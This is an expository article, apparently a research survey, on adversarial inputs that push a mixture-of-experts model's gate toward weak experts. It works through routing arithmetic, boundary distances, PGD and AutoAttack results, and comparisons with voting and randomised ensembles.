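# Adversarial attacks that steer inputs to the weakest expert in a mixture-of-experts model

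## How a gate chooses experts, and what an adversarial input is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that divides its inputs among many sub-networks called experts. A small learned network, the gate (often called the router), scores the experts for each input and selects the few that will run. The design dates from the early 1990s, and developers now use it widely in large language models and in models for images and video because it lets a model grow without a proportional increase in computation per input. It also gives attackers a target that an ordinary network lacks, the gate. A slight change to an input may change the gate's selection and send the input to an expert that handles it badly.

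Suppose an image classifier has four experts, and during training the gate sent most pictures of trucks to one and most pictures of birds to another. An attacker takes a photograph of a truck and makes each pixel lighter or darker by too little for a person to notice. The change shifts the gate's scores so that the bird expert ranks highest, and that expert mislabels the picture because it received hardly any trucks in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe much the same failure in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*. They were training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and its accuracy dropped sharply between the 80th and 90th pass through the data. They attributed the drop to the gate, which had begun to send altered images to a different and weaker expert.

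In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to cause such failures in models that recognise actions in video clips. Their attack alters a clip to push it towards the expert that the gate scored lowest for the original. They assume that a low score indicates a weak expert. For an attacker, however, the weakest expert is the one most likely to answer wrongly on the inputs the attacker can send to it, and a low gate score does not prove that an expert meets this definition.

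Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* that an altered input can attack a mixture-of-experts model in two ways. It can make the gate select the wrong experts, or it can leave the selection unchanged and make the selected experts produce wrong outputs.

### From gate scores to an output

In current models, the mixture is usually a layer inside a larger network, which may have several such layers. In *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, for example, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026) put them at the eighth, tenth and twelfth of a network's twelve stages, and each layer routes small patches of the picture separately.

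Whatever the layer receives is a list of numbers, $x$. The gate holds a list of learned weights $s_i$ for each expert $i$. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives that expert's score, $z_i = s_i \cdot x$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

What happens next depends on the kind of gate. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, define two versions for a layer with $E$ experts, where $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. With a hard gate, only the expert with the largest weight runs:

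$$f(x) = f_{i^*}(x), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \, p_i(x)$$

With a soft gate, all the experts run and the layer averages their outputs according to the weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

An example with three experts shows the difference. The last row gives the probability each expert would assign to the correct label, "truck".

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
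| Gate score $z_i$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| $e^{z_i}$ | 3.32 | 2.72 | 0.61 |
| Weight $p_i$ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Probability of "truck" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The hard gate runs expert 1, so the layer's output is 0.90. The soft gate gives 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.41 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.40, or about 0.57. If an attacker lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by the same amount, expert 2 leads by 1.15 to 1.05. Assuming for simplicity that the experts' own outputs don't change, the hard gate's output falls from 0.90 to 0.20, while the soft gate's falls from 0.57 to 0.52.

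Most working models use a method between these two called top-k routing, in which the k experts with the highest scores run and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Kada and colleagues compute the softmax over all the experts and keep the top k weights unchanged, so with k = 2 the output in the example is 0.53. The layer that *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced for language models instead keeps only the top k scores and then applies the softmax to them, so the weights become 0.55 and 0.45 and the output is 0.58.

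Some recent gates don't use a softmax. One is the gate in Kimi K3, a large language model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot announced in July 2026. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model, reports that the gate puts each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. The gate then adds a correction specific to each expert, selects the 16 experts with the highest sums, and weights them by their sigmoid values without the correction. To make this gate select a particular expert, an attacker has to raise that expert's corrected sum into the top 16.

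Experts that the gate doesn't select have a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them, which saves computation. Shazeer and colleagues built language models with anything from 4 to 4,096 experts, ran four at a time, and kept the computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. The largest version had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 24% lower than that of ordinary networks using the same amount of computation. Image classifiers scale in the same way. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) went from 2 experts to 32 with one active, and the amount of computation barely changed. According to Kimi (2026), Kimi K3 runs 16 of the 896 experts in a layer at a time, and Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, less than 4%.

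Without load balancing, a gate tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the experts it selects early train faster, so it selects them even more often. The extreme case is called routing collapse. One form of load balancing adds a training objective that penalises uneven use of the experts. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes another, in which the training procedure keeps adjusting a bias on each expert's score.

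### Adversarial inputs and how attackers find them

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, within a set limit, to make a model err. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state this formally. Let a classifier give each class $k$ a score $g_k$, and let $x$ be an input that it correctly assigns to class $c$. A valid input $z$ is adversarial if

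$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, z) \le \epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the attacker's budget. For images, researchers most often take $d$ to be the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

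Changes this small can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a weighted sum. If an image has $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ allow a shift of 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

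A gate score is a weighted sum of this kind, and in the example above the first expert led the second by only 0.2. The arithmetic applies directly only when the gate takes the pixels as input. A gate deep inside a network receives the output of earlier layers, so the attacker has to work back through those layers.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, does this with calculus. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss (a numerical measure of the model's error) gives the direction of change that raises the error. The attack moves every pixel a small step α in its direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

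$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left[x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \,\ell(f(x^t), y)\right)\right]$$

In the formula, $y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ is the loss, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and Π pulls the input back into the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

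Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. One of the video models that Wang and colleagues attacked classifies 49.78% of unaltered clips correctly, compared with 22.09% under PGD at a budget of 8/255 and 14.84% at 14/255.

The choice of attack can matter more than the budget. Croce and Hein found that PGD sometimes badly overestimates robustness, partly because of its fixed step size and the loss it usually uses. When a model is very confident in an answer, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input. On one such model, they divided all the output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, and PGD began to work.

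Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a different gradient-based attack, and a search that uses only the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

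For a mixture-of-experts model the gap can be very large. Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with four experts, which got 92.14% of clean images right. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 52.54% under PGD and 14.25% under AutoAttack. The PGD figure looks implausibly high for an undefended model (one that Chen and colleagues tested on the same dataset scored 0%), so it probably reflects a failure of the attack. The AutoAttack figure is also too high, because accuracy fell to 2.95% when Zhang and colleagues directed AutoAttack at the experts alone and fed the resulting images to the whole model. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower. Standard AutoAttack targets the model's final answer, not the gate itself.

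The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs that the developer keeps generating against it. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the model's loss on a training example, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss on average. This defence lowers accuracy on clean images. After ordinary adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mixture classified 53.74% of images correctly under PGD but only 79.08% of clean images, 13 percentage points fewer than the undefended model.

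### What the attacker knows

The gradient-based attacks above all assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a mixture of experts, this attacker can also compute every gate score, and so can see which expert an altered input would reach before sending it. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3. Researchers also assume white-box access when testing defences, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will usually withstand one who knows less.

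An attacker without the weights can work on a similar model and hope that the altered input transfers. It often does, because models with different designs and training data frequently misclassify the same adversarial input, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. But transferred attacks are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the best model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones. Wang and colleagues altered video clips to attack a mixture whose experts used 3D ResNet, a common video design, and its accuracy fell to 20.15%. Mixtures that used two other designs kept 66.90% and 81.79% accuracy on the same clips.

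Steering attacks presumably transfer less well between models than attacks that only aim for misclassification, because separately trained models learn different experts even when they share the same classes. An input that reaches a weak expert in the attacker's model may reach a competent one in the target.

Other attackers can tamper with the model itself, corrupting its training data or editing its weights to plant a bad expert. Steering attacks mainly come from attackers who can change only the input, whether or not they can see the weights. Tampering is relevant here when it creates a sabotaged expert and the gate then sends an altered input to that expert.

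## What happens at the boundary between two experts

To switch experts, an attacker who can change only the input has to move it across a routing boundary, the set of inputs at which two experts tie for selection. The attack's success depends on how far the input is from the boundary and how much the model's output changes at the boundary. For a linear gate, a short calculation gives the distance exactly.

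### The distance to the boundary

Take a gate with the linear scores $z_i = s_i \cdot x$, and suppose expert 1 leads expert 2. The gate margin is the difference between their scores:

$$m(x) = z_1 - z_2 = (s_1 - s_2) \cdot x$$

If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, the margin becomes $m(x) + (s_1 - s_2) \cdot \delta$, and the experts tie when this reaches zero. How small $\delta$ can be depends on how the budget measures it. An ℓ∞ budget, the usual kind for images, lets every entry change by up to ε. The attacker then does best by moving each entry the full ε against the sign of the matching entry of $s_1 - s_2$, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of that vector's absolute entries (its 1-norm). An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line length of $\delta$ instead. In that case the best direction is straight along $s_2 - s_1$, and the margin falls by ε times the ordinary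 length of the vector (its 2-norm). Setting the fall equal to the margin gives the two distances:

$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|s_1 - s_2\|_1}, \qquad d_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|s_1 - s_2\|_2}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived these formulas for classifiers in *DeepFool*, a method for finding the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer. The formulas also apply to a linear gate because it is a linear classifier whose classes are the experts. If the gate also adds a constant to each score, the constants affect the margin but not the norm.

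Suppose the gate vectors are $s_1 = (2, 0)$ and $s_2 = (0, 2)$ and the input is $x = (0.55, 0.45)$. The scores are 1.1 and 0.9, so the margin is 0.2. The difference $s_1 - s_2 = (2, -2)$ has a 1-norm of 4, which puts the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The attacker reaches the boundary by lowering the first entry and raising the second by 0.05 each, which makes both experts score 1.0. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is too small, since the best permitted change leaves expert 1 ahead by 0.07. With a budget of 14/255, about 0.055, the best change puts expert 2 ahead by 0.02.

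Multiplying both gate vectors by ten would raise the margin to 2 and expert 1's softmax weight from 0.55 to 0.88. The distance to the boundary would stay at 0.05, because the norm would also grow tenfold. A gate that gives one expert a high weight can therefore be as easy to switch as one that splits the weight almost evenly, and comparing margins between layers or models is of little use without the norms.

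Real images are easier to attack than this example because small changes add up across thousands of pixel values. If a gate read a CIFAR-10 picture directly and the entries of $s_1 - s_2$ had an average size of 0.01, an attacker facing a margin of 0.2 could reach the boundary by changing each pixel value by about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

The share of inputs near the boundary depends on the data. Rastegar (2026) proves in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* that the share with a margin below $w$ grows at most in proportion to $w$ when $w$ is small. The proof assumes that the score differences don't flatten out near the boundary and that the inputs don't concentrate there. If the difference between two experts' scores follows a standard normal distribution, about 8% of inputs have a margin below 0.1.

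In large language models, the router's scores for the last selected expert and the first unselected one are often close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this margin in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open models that run eight experts at a time out of 64 and 128, respectively. The median margin was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62 to 79% of decisions had a margin below 0.1. Rounding errors can switch decisions this close. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in how the computation is spread across processors. Early in training, a decision that switched between runs had a smaller margin than one that didn't in about 97 to 99% of comparisons.

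### Reachable experts

An expert is reachable from an input if the attacker can make the gate select it without exceeding the budget. The reachable set collects all such experts:

$$R_\epsilon(x) = \{\, i : \text{the gate selects expert } i \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \epsilon \,\}$$

In the example, the set contains only expert 1 at 8/255 and both experts at 14/255. It can only grow as the budget grows.

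With more than two experts, the distance formula still gives the nearest switch: compute it for every rival and take the smallest result. That tells the attacker how to get rid of the current expert, but not how to reach a chosen one. To be selected by a gate that runs one expert, a target $t$ has to beat all its rivals at once:

$$(s_t - s_j) \cdot (x + \delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne t$$

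If the example had a third expert with gate vector $(0.9, 0.9)$, that expert would score 0.9 on the original input, 0.2 behind expert 1. The formula puts the tie between these two at a distance of 0.1, but the change that produces the tie moves the input to $(0.45, 0.55)$, where expert 2 wins with a score of 1.1. In fact, expert 3 can't win on any picture, so no attacker can steer a picture to it, however weak it is. Pixel values are never negative, so the larger of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ is at least $x_1 + x_2$, which is more than expert 3's score of $0.9(x_1 + x_2)$ unless the picture is entirely black.

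Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied the same problem for classifiers that choose among thousands of words. A class wins if its score exceeds every other class's. Each of these inequalities restricts the input to one half of the space, and the class can win only if all the halves overlap somewhere. A linear programme, a standard optimisation method, either finds an input for which the class wins or proves that none exists. Grivas and colleagues limited every entry of the input to between −100 and 100. Replacing those limits with $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$ turns the programme into an exact test of whether an expert is reachable, provided the gate is linear and the attacker controls its input directly.

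"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" found words that the model could never rank first in only 13 of 150 language and translation models. Experts that no input can select are probably rarer still, because the problem arises mainly when there are more options than input dimensions. The gates that Puigcerver and colleagues tested choose among at most 32 experts using a 768-dimensional input. An attack that fails to reach an expert therefore usually fails because the attacker is not allowed to change the input enough.

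Top-k routing makes the attacker's task easier because the target expert only has to enter the top k. It does so at the boundary where the k-th and (k+1)-th scores tie. Three or more experts can tie there, but Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that an input drifting at random will, with probability one, first cross a boundary where exactly two experts tie. They leave deliberate attacks to future work, and an attacker who targets a particular expert may well have to move it past several others in the ranking.

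In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimate something close to a reachable set for text, where the attacker may change only a limited number of words. They hide a random fifth of the words in a sentence, record which experts the gate uses most across the remaining text, and repeat this many times. The experts that appear most often form a pool. A statistical test then gives the number of words that can change before the sentence's main experts might leave the pool. On a Qwen model with 60 experts per layer, they certified 64 of 100 test sentences with a pool of 12 experts, but none when they required exactly the same experts as before. The pool describes the most-used experts for a whole sentence, so the gate may still send a single word to an expert outside it.

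### Gates inside a deep network

The formulas above measure distance at the gate's input, which in a deep network is a list of numbers $h(x)$ that the earlier layers produce. The margin becomes $(s_1 - s_2) \cdot h(x)$, and the boundary is no longer flat in the space of input pictures. The more the earlier layers amplify a change to the picture, the smaller the change needed to reach the boundary.

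If the earlier layers have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which is an upper limit on how much their output can change per unit of change in their input, one can still put a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. When the gate's input is at distance $D$ from the boundary, the attacker must change the model's input by at least $D / L$ to reach it. This guarantee tends to be weak in practice, because a limit that holds for all inputs is usually far above the actual rate of change near any one of them. If an earlier layer has its own hard gate, there may be no finite $L$.

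The alternative is to search for the boundary. DeepFool, a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, approximates the curved boundary near the current input with a flat one, steps to it, and repeats until the decision changes. Applied to gate scores instead of class scores, it searches for the smallest change to the input that switches the expert. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) presents a variant that finds smaller changes. The choice of method matters a great deal, since on one CIFAR-10 network DeepFool needed changes about a fifth as large as those of a simpler method that takes a single gradient step. A successful search therefore proves that an expert is reachable, but a failed search doesn't rule it out, because a better method might succeed.

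Searching for an adversarial input is harder when the network has several mixture layers, because a switch in one changes what the later gates receive. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts in up to three layers of the language models Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, then used derivatives to predict how the model's preference between two answers would shift. When they prevented the later layers from changing experts, the average prediction error on Qwen3.6 fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002. When the later layers could switch, increasing the number of derivative samples from 5 to 20 barely reduced the error. They changed the experts rather than the input, but gradient attacks depend on the same derivatives. Such an attack can follow the gate's scores up to a boundary, but it can't use the gradient of the model's error to predict what the expert on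 the other side will do.

### The jump in the output

At a boundary, a hard gate's output jumps from $f_1(x)$ to $f_2(x)$, like the fall from 0.90 to 0.20 in the truck example of the previous section. Top-k routing reduces the jump. At the boundary, the expert that leaves and the expert that enters have the same score, so under a softmax they have the same weight $w$, and the layer's output changes by $w(f_1 - f_2)$. The expert that leaves had the smallest of k weights that add up to at most one, so $w$ can't exceed $1/k$. In a model that runs eight experts at a time, a single switch at the boundary replaces at most an eighth of the weighted mix. This partly offsets the thin margins in such models, although an attacker may be able to cause switches in many layers at once.

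Tran Huu and colleagues observed the jump in a four-layer CIFAR-10 model with 32 experts per layer, four of them active. They moved an input along the line perpendicular to its nearest boundary and recorded the third layer's output on both sides. The difference between the two outputs didn't shrink as the points came together. They had picked an input with a large jump, so the result confirms that large jumps occur in a trained model but not that they are common.

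### What makes a boundary dangerous

A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Puigcerver and colleagues analyse the soft gate, whose output $f(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x)$ changes continuously. Differentiating this sum with the product rule produces one part from the experts' outputs and another from the gate's weights. The weight of expert $i$ changes at the rate $p_i(s_i - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s} = \sum_j p_j s_j$ is the weighted average of the gate vectors. If expert $i$ has Lipschitz constant $L_i$, the result is their Lemma 1:

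$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_i p_i(x)\, L_i \;+\; \Big\| \sum_i p_i(x)\, f_i(x)\, \big(s_i - \bar{s}(x)\big) \Big\|$$

The left side is the steepest rate at which the output can change at $x$. The sum before the plus sign is the experts' contribution, an average of their sensitivities that can't exceed that of the most sensitive expert. The part after the plus sign is the gate's contribution, which measures how much the output changes because the weights shift from one expert to another.

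With two experts and a weight of $p$ on expert 1, the gate's contribution simplifies to

$$p(1-p)\,\big\| (f_1 - f_2)(s_1 - s_2) \big\|$$

On the boundary, $p$ is 1/2, so the factor in front is 1/4, its largest possible value. Far from the boundary, $p$ is close to 0 or 1 and the contribution approaches 0. The table gives the contribution's size for the example's gate vectors, whose difference has a 2-norm of 2.83.

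| Experts' outputs | On the boundary (p = 0.5) | Further away (p = 0.9) | Far away (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The gate's contribution disappears when the two experts give the same output, no matter how sharply the gate switches between them. The same is true for any number of experts, because the terms $p_i(s_i - \bar{s})$ add up to zero and so only differences between the experts' outputs matter. Crossing a boundary is therefore dangerous only where the experts on either side disagree.

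The same conclusion applies to hard gates. Dividing all the scores by a small temperature $\tau$ makes a soft gate behave more like a hard one. According to Rastegar, the total weight of all the experts except the leader is at most $(E-1)e^{-m/\tau}$, where $E$ is the number of experts and $m$ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. The two kinds of gate therefore differ only in a band around the boundary that narrows as $\tau$ shrinks. Within that band, the slope of the output grows in proportion to $1/\tau$, and in the limit the output jumps by $f_1 - f_2$.

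Some evidence suggests that most boundaries in trained models are harmless. When Felicio compressed the weights of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B to four bits, the set of selected experts changed in 40 to 57% of cases, counting each layer and text position separately, but these routing changes accounted for only 7 to 15% of the changes in the models' predicted words. Under milder, eight-bit compression, routing accounted for about half or more of the changes in predicted words. Puigcerver and colleagues' attacks on image models, described in a later section, also changed many selections with little loss of accuracy. But compression doesn't target particular boundaries, whereas an attacker can look for the few where the experts disagree.

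An attack can still succeed when the two experts agree at the boundary. After the gate switches, the attacker can use the rest of the perturbation budget against the new expert, and if that expert is more sensitive than the old one, a small further change may make it fail. In Lemma 1, this risk falls under the experts' contribution. Disagreement isn't always harmful, since two experts can differ in confidence and still rank the same label first.

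### When splitting the data makes experts less sensitive

The experts' contribution depends on how the gate divides the data. Puigcerver and colleagues compare a single linear model, trained on all the data by least squares, with $E$ linear experts that each fit one part of it. They assume that the assignment of inputs to experts is fixed in advance. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its weight vector, so the comparison is between the length of $w^*$ for the single model and $w_i^*$ for each expert. Their Theorem 1 is

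$$\|w^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{E} \Big( \max\big\{0,\; \|w_i^*\| - a\,\|X^\top y\| - b \sum_{j \ne i} \|X_j^\top y_j\| \big\} \Big)^2$$

Here $X$ and $y$ are all the inputs and their targets, and $X_j$ and $y_j$ are the ones that expert $j$ receives. The numbers $a$ and $b$ measure how far the data depart from a perfect split, in which each expert's inputs are orthogonal to every other expert's. Both are zero for a perfect split. If the experts' weight vectors also have equal lengths, each expert has a Lipschitz constant of $\|w^*\| / \sqrt{E}$. With $E = 32$ experts, the single model is almost six times as sensitive as each expert.

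A $\sqrt{E}$ reduction in the Lipschitz constant is the largest the theory allows. Bubeck and Sellke proved a minimum Lipschitz constant for any function that memorises its training data, which falls with the square root of the number of parameters. A mixture of $E$ experts has $E$ times as many parameters as the single model, so its minimum is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{E}$.

A bad split can make the experts more sensitive to input changes than a single model would be. Suppose one expert receives the input $(1, 0)$ and the other receives $(-1, 0)$, both with a target of 3. The experts' weight vectors are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, each of length 3. The single model's best weight vector is zero, so it is insensitive to input changes, but it is useless because it predicts 0 for both inputs.

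Assuming fixed routing rules out steering, because the gate can no longer respond to changes in the input. Suppose the training data consist of $(1, 0)$ with target 3 and $(0, 1)$ with target −3. The single model has the weight vector $(3, -3)$, of length 4.24, while the experts have $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$, each of length 3, so the split reduces sensitivity by the predicted factor of $\sqrt{2}$. But if the gate from the earlier example chooses between these experts, moving the input $(0.55, 0.45)$ by 14/255 changes the mixture's output from 1.65 to −1.51, while the single model's output changes only from 0.30 to −0.03. A clean split therefore exposes inputs that fall between the two experts' data, even though it protects inputs that resemble one expert's data. The training inputs are much safer because each is at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary.

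Puigcerver and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that requires the relation between inputs and targets to differ enough from one part of the data to another, instead of requiring the inputs to point in different directions. But experts that learn different relations give different outputs for the same input. Where a boundary passes through such inputs, the difference between the two outputs is the $f_1 - f_2$ in the gate's contribution.

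## A weak expert behind a gate compared with a weak member of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of complete models that do the same task. The system combines their answers by voting or averaging, or picks one model at random for each input. A mixture of experts looks similar, but an attacker who can influence its gate can partly control which expert answers, and this changes how much harm one weak member can do.

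### What the attacker has to achieve

For a given input, let $A_i$ be the set of changes within the budget that make member $i$ answer wrongly. All the members receive the same altered input, so the attacker needs a single change δ that defeats the whole system.

To succeed under majority voting, δ has to lie in more than half of the sets $A_i$. One bad member out of three isn't enough, because the other two outvote it. But it does make the attack easier: if one member is always wrong, the attacker has to fool only one more.

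If the system averages scores instead, the attack succeeds when the members' total score for some wrong class exceeds their total for the correct one. One bad member can be enough if it is confident and the others are not. Suppose three members average their probabilities over two classes, and one gives the correct class a probability of zero. The other two must then give that class more than 0.75 on average for the ensemble to choose it. If the members average raw scores, which have no upper limit, a single member can outweigh any number of others.

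An averaged ensemble can even be worse than its worst member. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows this with two linear classifiers, one computing $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $x_1 - x_2$. Both inputs in the example should get a positive score. On $(-1, 2)$ the scores are 1 and −3, and on $(-1, -2)$ they are −3 and 1. Each classifier gets one input right, and no perturbation shorter than about 0.7 changes that. The average is −1 for both inputs, so the ensemble gets both wrong even without an attack.

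With random choice, the system draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, and the attacker has to commit to δ before the draw. The best attack makes the system fail with probability

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}[\delta \in A_i]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if δ fools member $i$ and 0 otherwise. A bad member adds at most its own $\alpha_i$ to this sum. The protection comes from drawing the member independently of the input, so that, in the words of Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the choice "cannot be tampered by any adversary". Their 2023 paper proves that random choice never has a higher failure rate than the worst member.

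A gate makes its choice by looking at the input, which the attacker controls. Let $G_i$ be the set of changes within the budget after which the gate selects expert $i$. If the gate runs one expert, the attack succeeds when

$$G_i \cap A_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for at least one expert } i$$

The attacker can reach expert $i$ when $G_i$ isn't empty, but needs a change that is in both $G_i$ and $A_i$. If such a change exists, one bad expert is enough, however rarely the gate selects that expert on ordinary inputs. Top-k routing has both this problem and that of averaging, because the attacker can influence which experts enter the average and how much each one counts.

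### A worked example

Suppose three experts fail on 10%, 10% and 60% of attacked inputs when the attacker spends the whole budget on fooling that expert. The gate runs one expert at a time and normally sends 1% of traffic to expert 3. If the attack leaves the routing as it is, and expert 3 fails at its usual rate on the inputs it receives, the mixture's failure rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.105$$

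This is only half a percentage point more than if all three experts were good. Now suppose the attacker can make the gate select expert 3 on 70% of inputs:

$$0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.45$$

The 45% figure assumes that steering uses none of the budget, that expert 3 fails as often on steerable inputs as on others, and that the attacker steers whenever possible. An attacker who left an input with its usual expert when that expert was easier to fool would raise the rate to 47.8%, if the experts fail independently.

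Majority voting fails when at least two experts fail. If failures are independent, and one change can fool every expert that is vulnerable on a given input, the rate is

$$2 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.6) + (0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.4) + (0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.6) = 0.118$$

When one of the three experts is chosen at random with equal probability, the attacker can always target expert 3 alone and succeed 20% of the time (60% × 1/3). If one change fools every vulnerable expert, the success rate reaches its maximum of 26.7%, the average of the three experts' rates.

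| How the system combines the experts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Gate, routing unchanged | 10.5% |
| Majority vote, independent failures | 11.8% |
| Majority vote, highest possible | 20% |
| Random choice, equal probabilities | 20% to 26.7% |
| Gate, attacker reaches expert 3 on 70% of inputs | 45% |
| Gate, attacker reaches any expert on every input, independent failures | 67.6% |

The last row is higher than expert 3's own 60%, because the attacker can pick whichever expert is vulnerable on each input.

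Real failures are correlated, so a voting failure rate calculated by assuming independence is usually too low. Three experts that each fail on 10% of inputs would have a voting failure rate of 2.8% if they failed independently, but 10% if they all failed on the same inputs. In the example above, the rate rises from 11.8% to 19% if expert 3 fails wherever either of the others does. Correlation can also lower the rate slightly, to 10%, if experts 1 and 2 fail on exactly the same inputs and expert 3 fails on those too. The rate can't exceed 20%, because the attacker must fool expert 1 or expert 2, so voting fails less often than a steered gate whether or not the failures are independent.

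### Attacks on real ensembles

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combined defences, using up to 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their attacker knew every component and searched for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that defeated the whole combination.

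One of the defences, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's answers on an image with its answers on a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, it needed an average change of 4.76 to defeat the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination was easier to defeat than colour reduction alone, requiring an average change of 0.60 compared with 0.95.

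Another defence is closer to a mixture of experts. It has one general classifier and 20 specialists that each know only some of the ten digits, and it trusts an answer most when the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree. To attack it, Warren He and colleagues minimised the sum of the models' losses. For every image, they found a change that made all the models agree on a wrong digit they had chosen. On average, this change was only 81% larger than the change needed to fool a single classifier. If a gate had picked one specialist, the attacker would have had to fool only the gate and that specialist.

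He and colleagues' third target combined three detectors of adversarial inputs and raised an alarm if any one of them did. Evading all three increased the necessary change from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see, because the detectors' failures were correlated. Of the changes designed to evade one of the two stronger detectors, 92 to 96% also evaded the weakest. Changes designed to evade the weakest evaded each of the stronger two only 18 to 21% of the time. Adding a weak detector to this kind of system doesn't reduce its ability to catch attacks, but it contributes little.

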